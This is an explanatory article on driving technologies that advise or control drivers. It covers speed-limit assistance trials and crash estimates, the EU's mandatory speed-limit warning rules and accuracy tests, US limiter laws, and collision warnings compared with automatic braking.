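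Another option is to influence drivers without their knowledge. The paper on incentive-compatible routes describes earlier work on deliberately distorting traffic information so that drivers' selfish choices also help the network. This might work until drivers find out. Participants in the Illinois study resented speed advice that tried to steer them indirectly, and a navigation app that gives false travel times would deserve much less trust than that advice.

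The easiest solution is to recommend only detours that add almost no time to the driver's trip. Google Research tested this in ten large American cities, in an experiment published in *Nature Cities*. It changed Google Maps to prefer routes that avoided selected congested roads but had similar travel times. Over six months, the researchers switched between the new and old versions on different days. Speeds on the targeted roads rose by around 2%. Because the alternatives took about as long, the experiment can't show how many people would knowingly accept a slower route. But it suggests that an app with enough users can relieve congestion a little without asking any driver to give up much time.

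## Trials of speed-limit advice and speed-limit control

Most of the studies so far compared one kind of advice with another, or advice with none. Speed limits allow a more direct comparison of advice with control, because a car can use the same fact about the road in either way. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which older papers call intelligent speed adaptation, finds the local limit from a digital map, a camera that reads signs, or both. It comes in three forms:

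- Advisory ISA displays the limit and sounds a signal when the driver exceeds it.
- Overridable ISA stops the car from accelerating past the limit unless the driver cancels it.
- Non-overridable ISA holds the car to the limit whatever the driver wants.

Researchers often call the second form "voluntary", which makes it sound like advice, but it is a controlling system.

### Six months with a speed limiter

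Between 2004 and 2006, the University of Leeds and the engineering firm MIRA fitted 20 Skoda Fabia estate cars with overridable ISA and lent each to a series of drivers for six months at a time. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) analyses data from 79 drivers, who covered about 570,000 km in total. Half of the trials took place around Leeds and half in Leicestershire, and the drivers included both private motorists and people who drove for work.

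The car looked up the speed limit on a stored map. When the driver exceeded the limit, the system reduced the signal from the accelerator pedal to the engine. At more than 2% over, it also braked gently, and if the driver kept pressing the pedal hard, the pedal vibrated. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or flooring the accelerator. The limiter came back on when the car dropped below the limit or entered a zone with a different one.

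The table shows the share of their distance that people drove above the limit, and their 85th percentile speed (the speed below which they drove 85% of their distance). It leaves out 20 mph roads, which made up less than 1% of the driving.

| Speed limit (mph) | Over limit: before | Over limit: ISA on | Over limit: after | 85th percentile: before | 85th percentile: ISA on | 85th percentile: after | Distance with ISA overridden |
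|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 34.7 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 8.1% |
| 40 | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 43.4 | 41.4 | 43.5 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 52.8 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 7.0% |
| 60 | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 56.3 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 1.3% |
| 70 | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 78.0 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 16.3% |

On 30 mph roads, people with a working speed limiter drove above the limit for 35% of the distance but overrode the limiter for only 8%. They could speed without overriding it because the prototype let cars drift about 3 mph over the limit, and up to 5 mph over on steep downhill stretches. The 85th percentile speed is therefore a better measure of what changed than the share of distance driven above the limit. It fell by 2.5 mph on these roads, while the average speed fell by only 0.7 mph, so the limiter mostly removed fast driving. It made little difference on 60 mph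 roads, where bends and traffic already kept most people below the limit.

Men overrode the limiter for more of their driving distance than women did (9.3% against 6.6% on 30 mph roads, and 18.3% against 12.9% on 70 mph roads). Drivers under 40 overrode it more than older drivers. People who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more on 70 mph roads, but not in towns. Men and younger drivers used the limiter less even though they drove faster without it and so had more to gain from it.

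Drivers also overrode the system more often the further they drove with it, and Lai and colleagues couldn't find a distance at which overriding reliably levelled off. Results from four months of use may therefore be better than results over several years would be.

Speeding returned to roughly its old level in the final month. The earlier drop is therefore hard to explain by anything other than the limiter, even though the trial had no comparison group. The return also means that four months of driving with the limiter didn't create a habit of keeping to the speed limit. Participants' stated intention to speed was at its lowest at the end of the trial, but their driving hardly reflected this. They had become less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, and more likely to believe that it would make them feel good.

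### What the override is for

Drivers sometimes want to exceed the limit briefly to pass a slower vehicle. *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulator experiment in which 26 people followed slow cars on a rural road with occasional overtaking lanes. With overridable ISA, they switched the system off to overtake, and overtook as often as they did without it. With non-overridable ISA, they made almost half as many attempts, and successful overtakes fell by 59%.

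Overtaking is dangerous, so less of it is probably good. But the manoeuvres that drivers attempted without an override were riskier. Drivers spent an extra second in the hatched area at the end of the overtaking lane and showed some signs of cutting in more sharply. With either form of ISA, they also followed the car in front more closely before pulling out, presumably to shorten the manoeuvre. Removing the override prevents many bad decisions to overtake, but it gives drivers fewer ways to recover from those they still make.

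### Turning speeds into crashes

Carsten, in *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance*, gives the following estimates for the reduction in injury crashes among cars with each form of ISA in Great Britain:

| Form of ISA | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Advisory | 2.7% |
| Overridable | 12.0% |
| Non-overridable | 28.9% |

He estimates that the form that drivers cannot override would cut fatal crashes by 50%. On these figures, advice provides less than a tenth of the benefit of full control.

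Tate and Carsten (2008) explain in *Implementation Scenarios* that no ISA trial had yet been large enough to measure an effect on crashes, and that most could expect no injury crashes at all, with or without the system. The British cars recorded sudden hard braking, which might indicate a near miss, about 6 times per 100,000 km with the limiter engaged and 10 times otherwise. But there were only 43 such events, so the difference could easily be chance.

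Researchers instead measure how ISA changes speed, then use a formula from other research to convert this into crashes. The simplest is the power model:

injury crashes after / injury crashes before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)²

Injury crashes vary roughly with the square of mean speed, serious crashes with the cube and fatal crashes with the fourth power. If mean speed fell from 50 to 49 km/h, injury crashes would fall by about 4%, since (49/50)² = 0.96, serious crashes by about 6% and fatal crashes by about 8%.

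The link between speed and crashes is well established. Braking distance and the energy of an impact rise with the square of speed. Tate and Carsten cite Elvik and colleagues, who reviewed 98 studies and found that crashes or injuries fell in 95% of the cases where speeds had fallen. The exact formula relating speed to crashes is much less certain, especially for ISA, which changes the highest speeds far more than the average speed.

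Tate and Carsten therefore tried several formulas. This table gives their predictions for injury crashes on 30 mph roads if every vehicle had the system.

| What the formula uses | Advisory | Overridable | Non-overridable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed only (power model) | −0.3% | −5.4% | −12.8% |
| Mean speed and how much speeds vary | −1.3% | −19.5% | −34.3% |
| Share of drivers speeding, and by how much | −0.3% | −42.9% | −63.8% |
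| Crash risk at each speed, from Australian data | −0.8% | −15.0% | −39.6% |

The first row uses the same calculation as above. Mean speed on these roads fell from 26.70 to 25.97 mph with overridable ISA, and (25.97/26.70)² is 0.946, a reduction of 5.4%.

All four formulas rank the three forms in the same order, but their estimates of how well the overridable form works differ by a factor of eight. None of them is ideal. The third predicts that crashes would disappear if nobody broke the limit, which is absurd. Tate and Carsten preferred the fourth for both controlling forms on these roads. It comes from research that compared the speeds of cars before they crashed with the speeds of other cars at the same places. It takes proper account of very fast driving, but people who drive much faster than everyone else may also take other risks, which a limiter wouldn't stop.

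### How much weight the advisory figure can bear

Nobody in the British car trials drove with advisory ISA, which is the bigger problem for comparing advice with control. Tate and Carsten inferred its effect mainly from LAVIA, a French trial in which 90 people drove with both an advisory system and an overridable limiter. On 50 km/h roads, the French drivers spent 12.9% of their time above the limit without ISA, 12.5% with advice and 11.1% with the limiter. Advice therefore reduced speeding time by 0.4 percentage points, 22% of the limiter's 1.8-point reduction. Tate and Carsten assumed that British drivers would respond in the same proportion, which is why every formula in the table predicts such a small effect from advice.

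They also had to infer the effect of non-overridable ISA from the parts of the British trials in which drivers had left the limiter on. But drivers are more likely to leave a limiter on when traffic is keeping them slow anyway, so Tate and Carsten expect this method to understate the benefit. Only the figure for overridable ISA comes from British drivers using that form of ISA.

Doecke, Raftery and colleagues used a different method in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA)*. They took data from the recorders in crashed cars and calculated how much slower the impacts would have been with ISA. They estimate that fitting it to all vehicles would cut fatal and serious injuries by 5.1–9% with advice, 8.1–12.3% with an overridable system and 17.6% with a non-overridable one. By these estimates, advice achieves 29–51% of the benefit of full control, compared with 9% in Carsten's figures.

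The two sets of estimates cover different outcomes, so some of the gap between them may not be due to how drivers respond. But any estimate for advisory ISA depends on an assumption about how often drivers will slow down when the car beeps, and that could easily vary between countries and kinds of driver.

Estimates from five studies collected by SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, vary even more. The reductions in fatal crashes range from 4% to 24% for systems that only inform the driver, 3% to 32% for systems that warn, and 8% to 59% for systems that intervene. SWOV attributes this variation to differences in method and in the types of crash included. Its categories also differ from those of the British project. SWOV lists a 21% reduction from that project under "warning", although this probably refers to the overridable limiter. Stronger forms generally show larger reductions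 within each study, but the ranges overlap so much that comparing a figure for advice from one study with a figure for control from another would be misleading.

Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, predicted that a simple system that drivers could not override would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones. Carsten's later estimates were higher, at 28.9% and 50%.

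Tate, Frith and colleagues (2024) reviewed newer research for New Zealand's transport agency in *The potential for intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) to assist with road safety*. They concluded that drivers follow advisory ISA enough to make a useful difference. They estimated that its benefits would be about 1.7 times its costs, but they described the costs as largely unknown, and even a small cost per car greatly affected this estimate.

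### Evidence from company and city vehicles

Commercial fleets drive enough miles to produce crash counts. Western Express, an American trucking company, fitted its trucks with ISA that limits acceleration. According to CCJ's *U.S. fleets test emerging safety technology*, the average distance between accidents rose by 56% and speeding violations fell by 53% in the first year. That increase in distance means about 36% fewer accidents per mile. But the company installed collision mitigation technology at around the same time, and its safety director said he couldn't credit ISA with all of the improvement.

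New York City tested a limiter on about 400 of its own vehicles. The limiter took effect only at 11 mph over the limit, or 36 mph on a 25 mph street. *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist* reports that it still reduced speeding by 50% on 25 mph roads and 82% on 50 mph roads. In the FIA Foundation's *Smart Speed, Safer Streets*, the city's chief fleet officer says it was particularly effective for habitual speeders, with a reduction of 50%.

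Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, studied 13 fleets that use limiting systems and found that most considered them effective at reducing speeding. These fleets had chosen to install intelligent speed assistance (ISA), partly to save money on violations and insurance, so they may be unusually enthusiastic about it. Fleets also avoid the main obstacle to ISA in private cars, where the person who decides whether to fit the limiter also has to drive with it.

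### The drivers who want it least

The New Zealand review found that drivers prefer the less restrictive forms of ISA, while the most restrictive form reduces speed the most. Carsten and colleagues describe a small test in which motorcyclists showed the same preference. After 33 riders tried two versions on a closed track, 64% would at least consider having advisory ISA on their own motorcycle, but only 39% would consider the version that also reduced the throttle.

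Drivers may like speed-limit advice partly because they can easily ignore it. In 2024, CollisionWeek reported an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that seven in ten American drivers whose cars display a visual speeding alert leave it on. Yet about half of drivers in a survey cited by Claims Journal's *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows* (2024) admitted to going at least 15 mph over the limit in the past month.

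On Carsten's figures, a weaker system is unlikely to gain enough extra users to save more lives than a stronger one. If all drivers would benefit equally, overridable ISA in 23% of cars would prevent as many injury crashes as advisory ISA in every car (0.225 × 12.0% = 2.7%). Non-overridable ISA in 42% of cars would match overridable ISA in every car.

The choice is much closer on the estimates by Doecke and colleagues, in which overridable ISA would need to be in roughly 63% to 73% of cars to match advice in every car. In the British trials, people who intended to speed found ISA less useful and less satisfying than others did. If they also refuse to buy it, the cars that have it will mostly belong to people who were driving slowly anyway and benefit less from it. The stronger forms of ISA will then need even more users to do better than universal advice.

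Tate, Frith and colleagues found that incentives for following advisory ISA in fleets work better on drivers who are already more compliant. However, repeat offenders improved when ISA came with rewards and was used as a means of control.

Making ISA compulsory would reach the drivers who refuse to use it, and more than half of the British participants supported this. After six months, 54% were willing to have ISA in their own car if they could choose when to use it, but 62% approved of requiring it in all new vehicles, and 56% approved of making everyone use it. Some people may dislike being the only slow driver on the road more than they dislike driving slowly. The participants were volunteers, though, and the drivers most hostile to ISA probably never applied.

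Tate and Carsten modelled what share of fatal crashes intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) would prevent between 2010 and 2070. They estimated 10% if buyers were left to choose whether to have it, and 26% if the government required ISA that drivers could override and then removed the override in 2045.

Supporters of ISA reply that people come to accept it once they have used it. In the British trials, satisfaction dipped after the first month with the limiter, then rose, and was highest after the researchers had switched it off. Ratings of usefulness followed a similar pattern, but those changes were not statistically significant. However, participants also overrode the limiter more over the same months and grew more confident that they could disengage it, so some of them may have liked it more because they had learned how to disengage it.

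Experience can also make people less accepting. New Zealand drivers told Tate, Frith and colleagues that they switched off systems that gave speeding alerts based on the wrong limit. This problem matters more now that the European Union requires ISA in all new vehicles. One British lorry driver had a low opinion of overridable ISA, which fell further after he used it on his delivery route for six weeks. He thought it made the roads more dangerous and didn't want it in his truck even if he could choose when to use it. But he rarely overrode it, and he sped less while it was on.

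## Europe's mandatory speed-limit warnings

The European Union has made intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory, but each carmaker decides whether its system advises the driver or controls the car's speed. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, a vehicle safety law from November 2019, requires ISA in cars, vans, lorries and buses. New models have needed it since July 2022, and every new car sold since July 2024. Cars already on the road are exempt.

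The law left the details to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets carmakers choose among four responses to speeding, from sounding a short beep to slowing the car automatically. The driver must be able to override and switch off whichever one the carmaker chooses.

### Four responses to speeding

Every system must display the limit when the car exceeds it. The car must then do one of the following:

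| Response | What the driver notices | When it starts | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed sound | A flashing light, then a beep or a voice | Light within 1.5 s, sound after 3–6 s | 5 s of sound |
| Delayed vibration | A flashing light, then a pedal that vibrates or stiffens | Light within 1.5 s, pedal after 3–6 s | 12 s of vibration |
| Pedal resistance | An accelerator pedal that pushes back | Within 1.5 s | 20 s |
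| Speed control | Less engine power, and in some cars braking | Within 1.5 s | Until the driver overrides it |

The Commission calls the first two responses "cascaded" because the sound or vibration follows the light. At a steady speed, the delay is six seconds for a driver just over the limit, five at 10% over, four at 20% and three at 30%.

If a driver holds 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a light flashes, and five seconds later, after another 76 metres, the car beeps. The beeping stops within five seconds even if the driver doesn't slow down. It needn't start again until the driver drops below the limit and then exceeds it again, or enters a zone with a lower limit. On a long motorway, a driver can therefore speed for an hour and hear only five seconds of beeping.

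Pedal resistance is harder to classify as advice or control. The engine still responds to the pedal, so the system is technically advisory. But if the driver keeps pressing with the same force, the pedal rises and the car slows, and in that respect the system works like a controlling one.

Speed control brings the car down to the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. Drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the rules forbid carmakers from requiring them to floor the pedal. The limiter in the British trials was harder to override because drivers had to press a red button or floor the pedal. Estimates based on those trials may therefore overstate how many crashes Europe's version will prevent.

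Drivers can also switch off the whole system, or just the warning or speed control, until the next time they start the car. Carmakers may add a button that mutes a single warning, or a setting that silences the sound but leaves the flashing light.

### The dispute over sound warnings

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected when the Commission's draft allowed delayed sound warnings. It wanted to limit carmakers to pedal resistance or speed control, each with a visual warning. It argued that nobody had tested delayed sound and that the law required feedback to be "appropriate and effective". It cited estimates that purely visual advice would prevent 5–10% of fatal crashes, compared with 20–25% for the two options it preferred.

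ETSC also expected drivers to switch the sound off. It had commissioned a simulator study from Carsten's group at the University of Leeds, in which 30 people drove a 14.3-kilometre route without ISA and then with each of five versions. They rated how useful and how satisfying each version was, with negative scores meaning an unfavourable rating.

| Response | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
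| Sound | 0.61 | −0.78 |
| Vibrating pedal | 0.59 | −0.80 |
| Pedal resistance | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Speed control with vibrating pedal | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| Speed control alone | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Speed control alone was the only version that people found satisfying on balance. This is surprising because the New Zealand review found that drivers prefer less restrictive forms of ISA. Perhaps a limiter sounds worse than a warning in a questionnaire but is less irritating in practice because it doesn't repeatedly alert the driver. As with the Illinois study, though, a short simulator drive is weak evidence about everyday use.

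The study tested an ordinary sound warning, but the Commission was proposing a delayed one that stopped after a few seconds. The Commission hoped a shorter sound would be less annoying. Carsten thought it would still annoy drivers, especially with passengers in the car, and that the delay would make the warning less effective.

ETSC gave two very different figures for how many drivers would switch off a sound warning. A survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, found that drivers would be 90% likely to do so. The survey measured what drivers expected to do, and the Helsinki and Amsterdam detour trial showed how badly such answers can predict behaviour.

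The other figure came from TomTom's records of more than 100,000 people who used its AmiGO navigation app in the first half of 2020. The app's speed warning was off by default. Of all users, 79% turned it on, and 30% of those later turned it off, which left about 55% with it on.

ETSC treated the 30% as a conservative estimate for cars, because the app's sound was less intrusive. The app's users had also chosen to have the warning. But a car's warning comes back on every time the driver starts the car, so some people who would disable it once may not bother to keep doing so.

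The Commission kept the sound option. It said that some vehicles can't use every kind of feedback for technical reasons, so it specified several methods, which it described as "comparably safe and effective", and let carmakers choose. It also wanted the rules to leave room for new technology. But the Commission acknowledged in the same regulation that nobody could assess how effective the methods were in real driving until many equipped cars were on the road. It therefore lacked the real-driving evidence to show that they were comparable.

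During negotiations over the law, carmakers argued that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) gave too many false warnings, because maps go out of date and road signs differ between countries. That is a reasonable argument for having ISA warn drivers rather than control the car's speed, since a wrong limit does less harm when the car only beeps.

ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) blames the sound option on "strong and sustained industry pressure". If so, carmakers pressed for the version that their own survey indicated customers would switch off. A cynical explanation is that they wanted it because a sound warning is cheap to fit and easy for drivers who dislike it to switch off.

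### Measuring what drivers do

The Commission arranged to check its decision with data. Carmakers must report three things:

- how much of the time or distance people drive with ISA on and with it off
- how much they drive within the limit that the system has detected, and how much they override it
- how long, on average, they leave the system on before switching it off

They must report the first of these separately for sound, vibration, pedal resistance and speed control. National approval authorities combine the figures and send them to the Commission. Reporting began in July 2024 and was due at least every six months for two years.

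These data could settle the argument about the 30% and the 90%, but they have two weaknesses. Carmakers may collect them from their own test vehicles or from volunteer customers, and drivers in both groups probably switch off ISA less often than the general public. The required figures also leave out drivers' baseline behaviour, so if people with speed control speed less than people with beeps, they may already have been slower drivers who bought a different make of car.

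The regulation called for an assessment of the four responses by the end of 2025. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026) listed ISA among several technologies "producing measurable safety benefits", but gave no figure for it. Public evidence on how many drivers disable ISA still comes mainly from surveys and indirect measures such as the TomTom data. *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) reports an Australian insurer's finding that 60% of drivers disable safety systems, but that figure covers driver aids in general.

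### Misread signs

To be approved, an ISA system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive of about 400 kilometres. It must also be correct for at least 80% of the distance on each of urban roads, roads outside towns, and motorways or similar roads. In a separate test, it must recognise a few individual signs within two seconds of passing them.

The test excludes damaged or hidden signs. The system may also ignore special conditions that change a national limit, such as the weather, and assume the most common case. For example, the limit on French motorways falls from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a car that keeps displaying 130 can still be correct under the rules.

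In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, published results from tests of three cars on real roads. It scored the cars by distance, as the EU does, and also at each change of speed limit, where it ignored delays of up to two seconds. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the best and worst cars.

| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, by change of limit |
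|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The third car was a Tesla Model Y, according to *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026). Its scores must have fallen in between. Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars.

The MG met the EU's standard for distance even though it got about one in four speed-limit changes wrong. Each error has little effect on the score because it lasts only until the car reads another sign. For example, if the limit changes 40 times on a 100-kilometre drive and the car misses ten of the changes, showing the wrong limit for 870 metres each time, it is wrong for 8.7 kilometres and scores 91.3% by distance.

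But drivers most need to know the limit just after it has changed. A 300-metre school zone makes up less than 0.1% of the EU's test drive, so a car could miss it entirely with almost no effect on its score.

Thatcham wants regulators to add a test based on changes in the speed limit. The Commission's original draft included one. ETSC had asked for a tougher version, with a success rate of at least 99% for signs that show a number and 95% for signs that only imply a limit, such as those marking the start of a town. The regulation adopted in 2021 bases its real-world driving test on distance alone.

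Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, judged the speed assistance on both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series only "adequate" after test drives of about 60 miles. It is now introducing tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries, during which sensors will record how each car's driver aids, including ISA, respond to signs and road conditions. A poor rating can't keep a car off the market, but it gives carmakers a reason to do better than the legal minimum.

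### How wrong limits undermine right ones

Drivers can check speed-limit advice much more easily than advice to slow down for a traffic jam they can't see, because a driver who has just seen a 40 sign can tell that a display showing 60 is wrong. But ISA is most useful to drivers who missed the sign, and they can judge the display only by how often it has been right before. Each mistake that drivers catch makes them less likely to believe the display when they have no other information.

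Careful drivers also get most of the false warnings. Suppose half of a system's misreadings are too low, which triggers a warning, and half are too high, which prevents one. Two drivers each pass through 100 speed zones. One speeds in 10 of them and the other in 50, and otherwise both drive exactly at the limit. The table shows the share of each driver's warnings that are given when the driver is actually speeding.

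| Driver | System that misreads 25% of changes | System that misreads 10% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds in 10 zones | 44% | 68% |
| Speeds in 50 zones | 88% | 95% |

With the worse system, the careful driver hears 20 warnings, more than half of them false. The habitual speeder hears 50, most of them correct. The careful driver, who was willing to follow the system, therefore has more reason to distrust it than the speeder, who needs it but may dislike it anyway.

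All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Few people would obey these, but they make the system look unreliable. In *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026), Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out any reading that isn't a legal limit in the country where the car is being driven. This should be easy, and it is strange that carmakers hadn't already done it.

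Misreading a speed limit matters much more if the car acts on it. The Institute of Transport Administration's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026) reports Thatcham's warning that an implausible limit could make a car brake or accelerate harshly if its cruise control adopts the limits it reads.

Europe's rules are slightly harder to judge from Britain, where sources disagree on whether new cars must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Autocar describes it as compulsory, but the motoring organisation RAC says it isn't.

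### Will European cars have to slow themselves?

In July 2026, newspapers reported that the EU was considering a system that would automatically keep cars to the speed limit from 2030. InsideEVs' *EU Wants To Use Satellites To Automatically Prevent Your Car From Speeding* traces the story to the Daily Mail and notes that there is no official plan to require such a system. Jacobs, in *EU wants to introduce system that automatically slows speeding cars*, cites the Dutch newspaper AD, whose unnamed sources said the Commission was exploring the idea.

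The Commission may well be exploring a compulsory speed limiter, but it hasn't proposed one. newmobility.news' *Could satellite speed control become EU's next road-safety battle?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. In its February report, the Commission promises to evaluate the vehicle safety law in 2027 and to speed up the introduction of advanced safety systems, but it doesn't list a compulsory limiter among its planned actions on vehicles.

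The headlines about satellites are also misleading, because satellites would only tell the car where it is. The car's own computer would reduce the speed, as it already does in cars whose makers chose the speed control option. The simplest change would be to make that option compulsory and keep the override. Removing the override would be a much bigger step, because current law guarantees it.

ETSC's *Commission urban mobility expert group backs action on speed limits* reports that the Expert Group for Urban Mobility, which advises the Commission on city transport, wants a stronger minimum standard for ISA that would require it to limit speed and not just give an alert. The group's *Recommendations for the Commission’s mid-term review* (2024) carries a notice that it represents only its authors' views.

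In December 2025, however, the Commission proposed a new category of small electric cars and planned to freeze their safety standards for ten years. ETSC (2026) opposes this and says that the car industry asked for the freeze because of development costs. Such cars would still need ISA under today's rules, but a tougher requirement in 2030 might not apply to them.

An official denial that a rule is planned is weak evidence that it won't be adopted later. The Truth About Cars' *EU Pushes Back Against British Government & Media on "Big Brother" Speed Limiters* (2013) describes how the Commission rebutted a similar story in the British press that year. The Commission said it had supported research into ISA and was consulting on limiters already fitted to lorries and buses. Six years later, ISA became law in a milder form than the newspapers had feared.

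The 2030 date looks optimistic. The current law applied to new models about two years and seven months after it was adopted, and to all new cars two years after that. If the European Parliament and national governments adopted a stronger law by November 2027, it would apply to new models in mid-2030 and to all new cars in mid-2032 on the same timetable. They would have to work very fast, since the Commission plans to carry out its evaluation in 2027.

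### America's limiters for convicted drivers

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 961, which would have required new cars from the 2030 model year to give one brief visual and audible alert each time the driver went more than 10 mph over the speed limit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the federal government already sets vehicle safety standards and that a separate California rule would create a patchwork of regulations.

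The 10 mph margin would have made the warnings easier to tolerate. A driver going exactly 40 mph in a 40 zone would get no warning even if the car misread the sign as 30, so most small errors would not cause false alarms. But a driver going 35 mph in a 25 zone, where people may be walking, would get no warning either. Europe's rules allow more false alarms so that drivers are warned about this kind of speeding.

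Other American lawmakers have skipped warnings and chosen devices that limit a car's speed, but only for dangerous drivers. A Virginia law passed in 2025 and effective July 2026 lets judges order serious speeders to install a device that stops their car from exceeding the limit. Washington State passed its own law in 2025, effective in 2029, and Washington, D.C. had already adopted the idea.

Most European drivers of new cars get advice or a limiter they can easily override, while American states impose stricter control on a few people and require nothing of everyone else. The American approach applies limiters to the drivers on whom advice is least likely to work. It is also easier to defend politically, because most voters don't expect to be given a limiter themselves. Drivers who would otherwise lose their licence may welcome even a strict one.

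The weakness of court-ordered devices is that they reach only speeders whom the police catch, and only after an offence. Employers can act before anyone is convicted, as New York City did when it fitted limiters to its own vehicles.

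## Collision warnings compared with automatic braking

Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a sound or flash when the car is about to hit something ahead, and leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes itself, usually after a warning. A driver approaching stopped traffic has only a few seconds to respond, whereas one who ignores a speed-limit warning can usually slow down a minute later without harm. Enough American cars have had one system, both or neither for researchers to count their crashes, so this comparison of advice with control depends less on simulators and formulas than the speed-limit comparison does.

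### How a car decides that a crash is coming

A radar or camera measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is shrinking. The simplest measure of danger is

time to collision = gap / closing speed

The warning sounds when this time falls below a threshold.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) towards a stationary queue. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels about 42 metres before braking. Braking at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, takes about 48 metres more. The driver therefore needs 90 metres to stop, and the warning must come at least 3.2 seconds before the collision. In general,

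latest useful warning = reaction time + closing speed / (2 × deceleration)

A car that brakes by itself has almost no reaction time, so it can wait to brake until 1.7 seconds before the collision. The table shows what happens if the warning or the automatic braking comes later than it should.

| Response | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at 3.2 s, driver reacts in 1.5 s | 48 m | No impact |
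| Warning at 2.5 s, driver reacts in 1.5 s | 28 m | 65 km/h |
| Automatic braking at 1.7 s | 48 m | No impact |
| Automatic braking at 1.5 s | 42 m | 37 km/h |

The late warning comes a second before the late automatic braking, but the warned driver's car still hits the queue with about three times as much energy as the car that brakes automatically.

Simple time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, misses some dangers. If two cars are both doing 100 km/h, 25 metres apart, the closing speed is zero and the formula shows no danger. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², after one second the gap is 21 metres and the closing speed is 8 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 2.6 seconds. But the front car is still slowing, so the cars will actually collide in 1.5 seconds. A driver who is warned then and takes 1.5 seconds to react will touch the brake just as the cars collide.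 A good system therefore also has to measure how quickly the closing speed is changing.

### Rear-end crashes

The best comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 states for 2010 to 2014. Most of the systems were optional, so Cicchino could compare crashes per insured vehicle year between cars that had them and the same models without them. Two Volvo models had a standard system that braked at speeds up to 19 mph without first warning the driver, so Cicchino compared these with similar luxury cars from other makers.

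| Type of crash | Warning alone | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Hitting it, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Hitting it, with injuries to people outside the car | −18% | −44% | −59% |
| Being hit from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the 18%, which was marginal.

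Warnings alone reduced crashes about half as much as warnings with automatic braking, but reduced crashes with injuries only about a third as much. One likely reason is that automatic braking lowers the speed of crashes it can't prevent, while a warning does nothing if the driver doesn't respond. The effect of warnings on injuries is also less certain. An earlier IIHS analysis, *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, estimated a 6% reduction, which was not statistically significant.

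People who pay extra for a collision warning may be more careful drivers than those who don't. Cicchino controlled for other influences on crash risk, but carefulness is hard to measure. A possible sign of this problem is in the bottom row of the table. Cars with warnings were hit from behind 13% less often, although a warning about the road ahead has no obvious way of preventing these crashes. Perhaps warned drivers brake earlier and more gently, which helps the driver behind. But if careful buyers explain the whole 13%, and their care reduces both kinds of crash equally, the warning itself prevents only about 16% of the crashes it targets (0.73 / 0.87 = 0.84).

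Drivers in both groups had chosen an optional safety system, so the advantage of braking over warnings is harder to attribute to careful buyers. However, the two groups came partly from different makes, so differences between the cars or their owners may still have affected the results.

The 20% increase in being hit from behind is a drawback of automatic braking, because a car that stops suddenly gives the driver behind less time to react. If every car had both collision warning and automatic braking, and the two effects combined independently, rear-end crashes would fall by 40% rather than 50% (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6).

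Later IIHS research looked at General Motors cars. Occupational Health & Safety's *Latest Study Confirms Value of Automatic Braking Systems* (2018) reports that cars with both collision warning and automatic braking had 43% fewer front-to-rear crashes than the same models with neither, and 64% fewer such crashes with injuries.

Lorries are an exception. In IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too*, warnings and automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by similar amounts. The institute hadn't expected this, and suggests that the cause may be who drives lorries and how they drive, or differences between the systems haulage companies used. If the drivers are the reason, warnings may work much better for professionals than for the general public.

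### The newest crash counts

The largest studies of automatic braking come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the American road safety regulator NHTSA. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) combined records of 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

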